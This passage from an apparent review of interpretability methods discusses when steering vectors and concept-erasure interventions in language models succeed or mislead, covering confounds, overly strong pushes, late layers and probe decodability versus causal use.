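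*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared 36 behaviours in a chat version of Llama 2 to find out when steering works. Each training example gave the difference between a representation with the behaviour and one without it. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of representations were further apart along the steering vector, both of which researchers can check before steering the model.

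Braun attributes the unreliability to nonlinear encodings, which a single vector approximates badly. The same pattern would appear if additivity failed, because the differences would then vary between contexts even if the encoding within each context were a straight line.

### What an intervention can get wrong

Removing a concept also removes whatever correlates with it in the probing dataset. In the confounded song example, the mean difference pointed more towards "electronic" than towards "recent". Erasing that direction would damage a network that uses only the instruments, and we might wrongly conclude that the network uses the date. LEACE doesn't prevent this, because it makes the class means equal with the smallest possible change, and the confound is part of the difference between those means.

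Giving the labels back wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake. The date predicts the instruments for 90 percent of these songs, so a retrained output layer could predict the instruments from the dates and recover most of the lost performance. A balanced dataset or matched pairs would be a better safeguard.

Steering has the opposite weakness, because too strong a push can produce representations that never occur normally. Modell's push for release years may have been too strong in this way. Pushes of the same length in random directions are a useful control. The distance check in the gorilla study is also useful, but it covers only the final vector and could miss unusual activity in between. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, sets a stricter standard by requiring steering to produce the same actions as changing the input. A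 push that merely changes the output doesn't meet this standard, but applying it requires inputs in which only the concept changes.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the network may use the concept but encode it in a different direction from the one researchers tried. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, restricting probes to directions that strongly affect the output made steering much more effective, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. The unrestricted probes had relied partly on directions that predict the concept but barely influence the output. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) similarly warns that a direction that predicts whether a model's reasoning will succeed may not be the best one for steering that reasoning.

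The intervention may also come too late in the network, as when Modell changed release dates from layer 20 onwards. Removal in an early layer can fail because later layers restore the concept. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The projection deletes only what a linear probe can read. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear predictor may still recover the rest, and the later layers may be able to do the same because they are also nonlinear.

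When removing what a probe finds doesn't change a network's behavior, the result is more convincing if researchers can also show what the network uses instead. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this for small transformers that predict closing brackets. A probe could read how deeply the brackets were nested, with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the depth direction didn't reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. The right closing bracket depends on the most recently opened bracket that is still open, not on how many are open. The researchers gave the model a corrupted input and replaced its activations, one place at a time, with those from the correct input. Replacing them before the attention step of layer 1 had essentially no effect, but replacing them just after it restored the right answer every time. Blocking that step's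 attention to the relevant opening bracket also reduced accuracy, which is good evidence that the model finds the bracket directly and doesn't need the depth.
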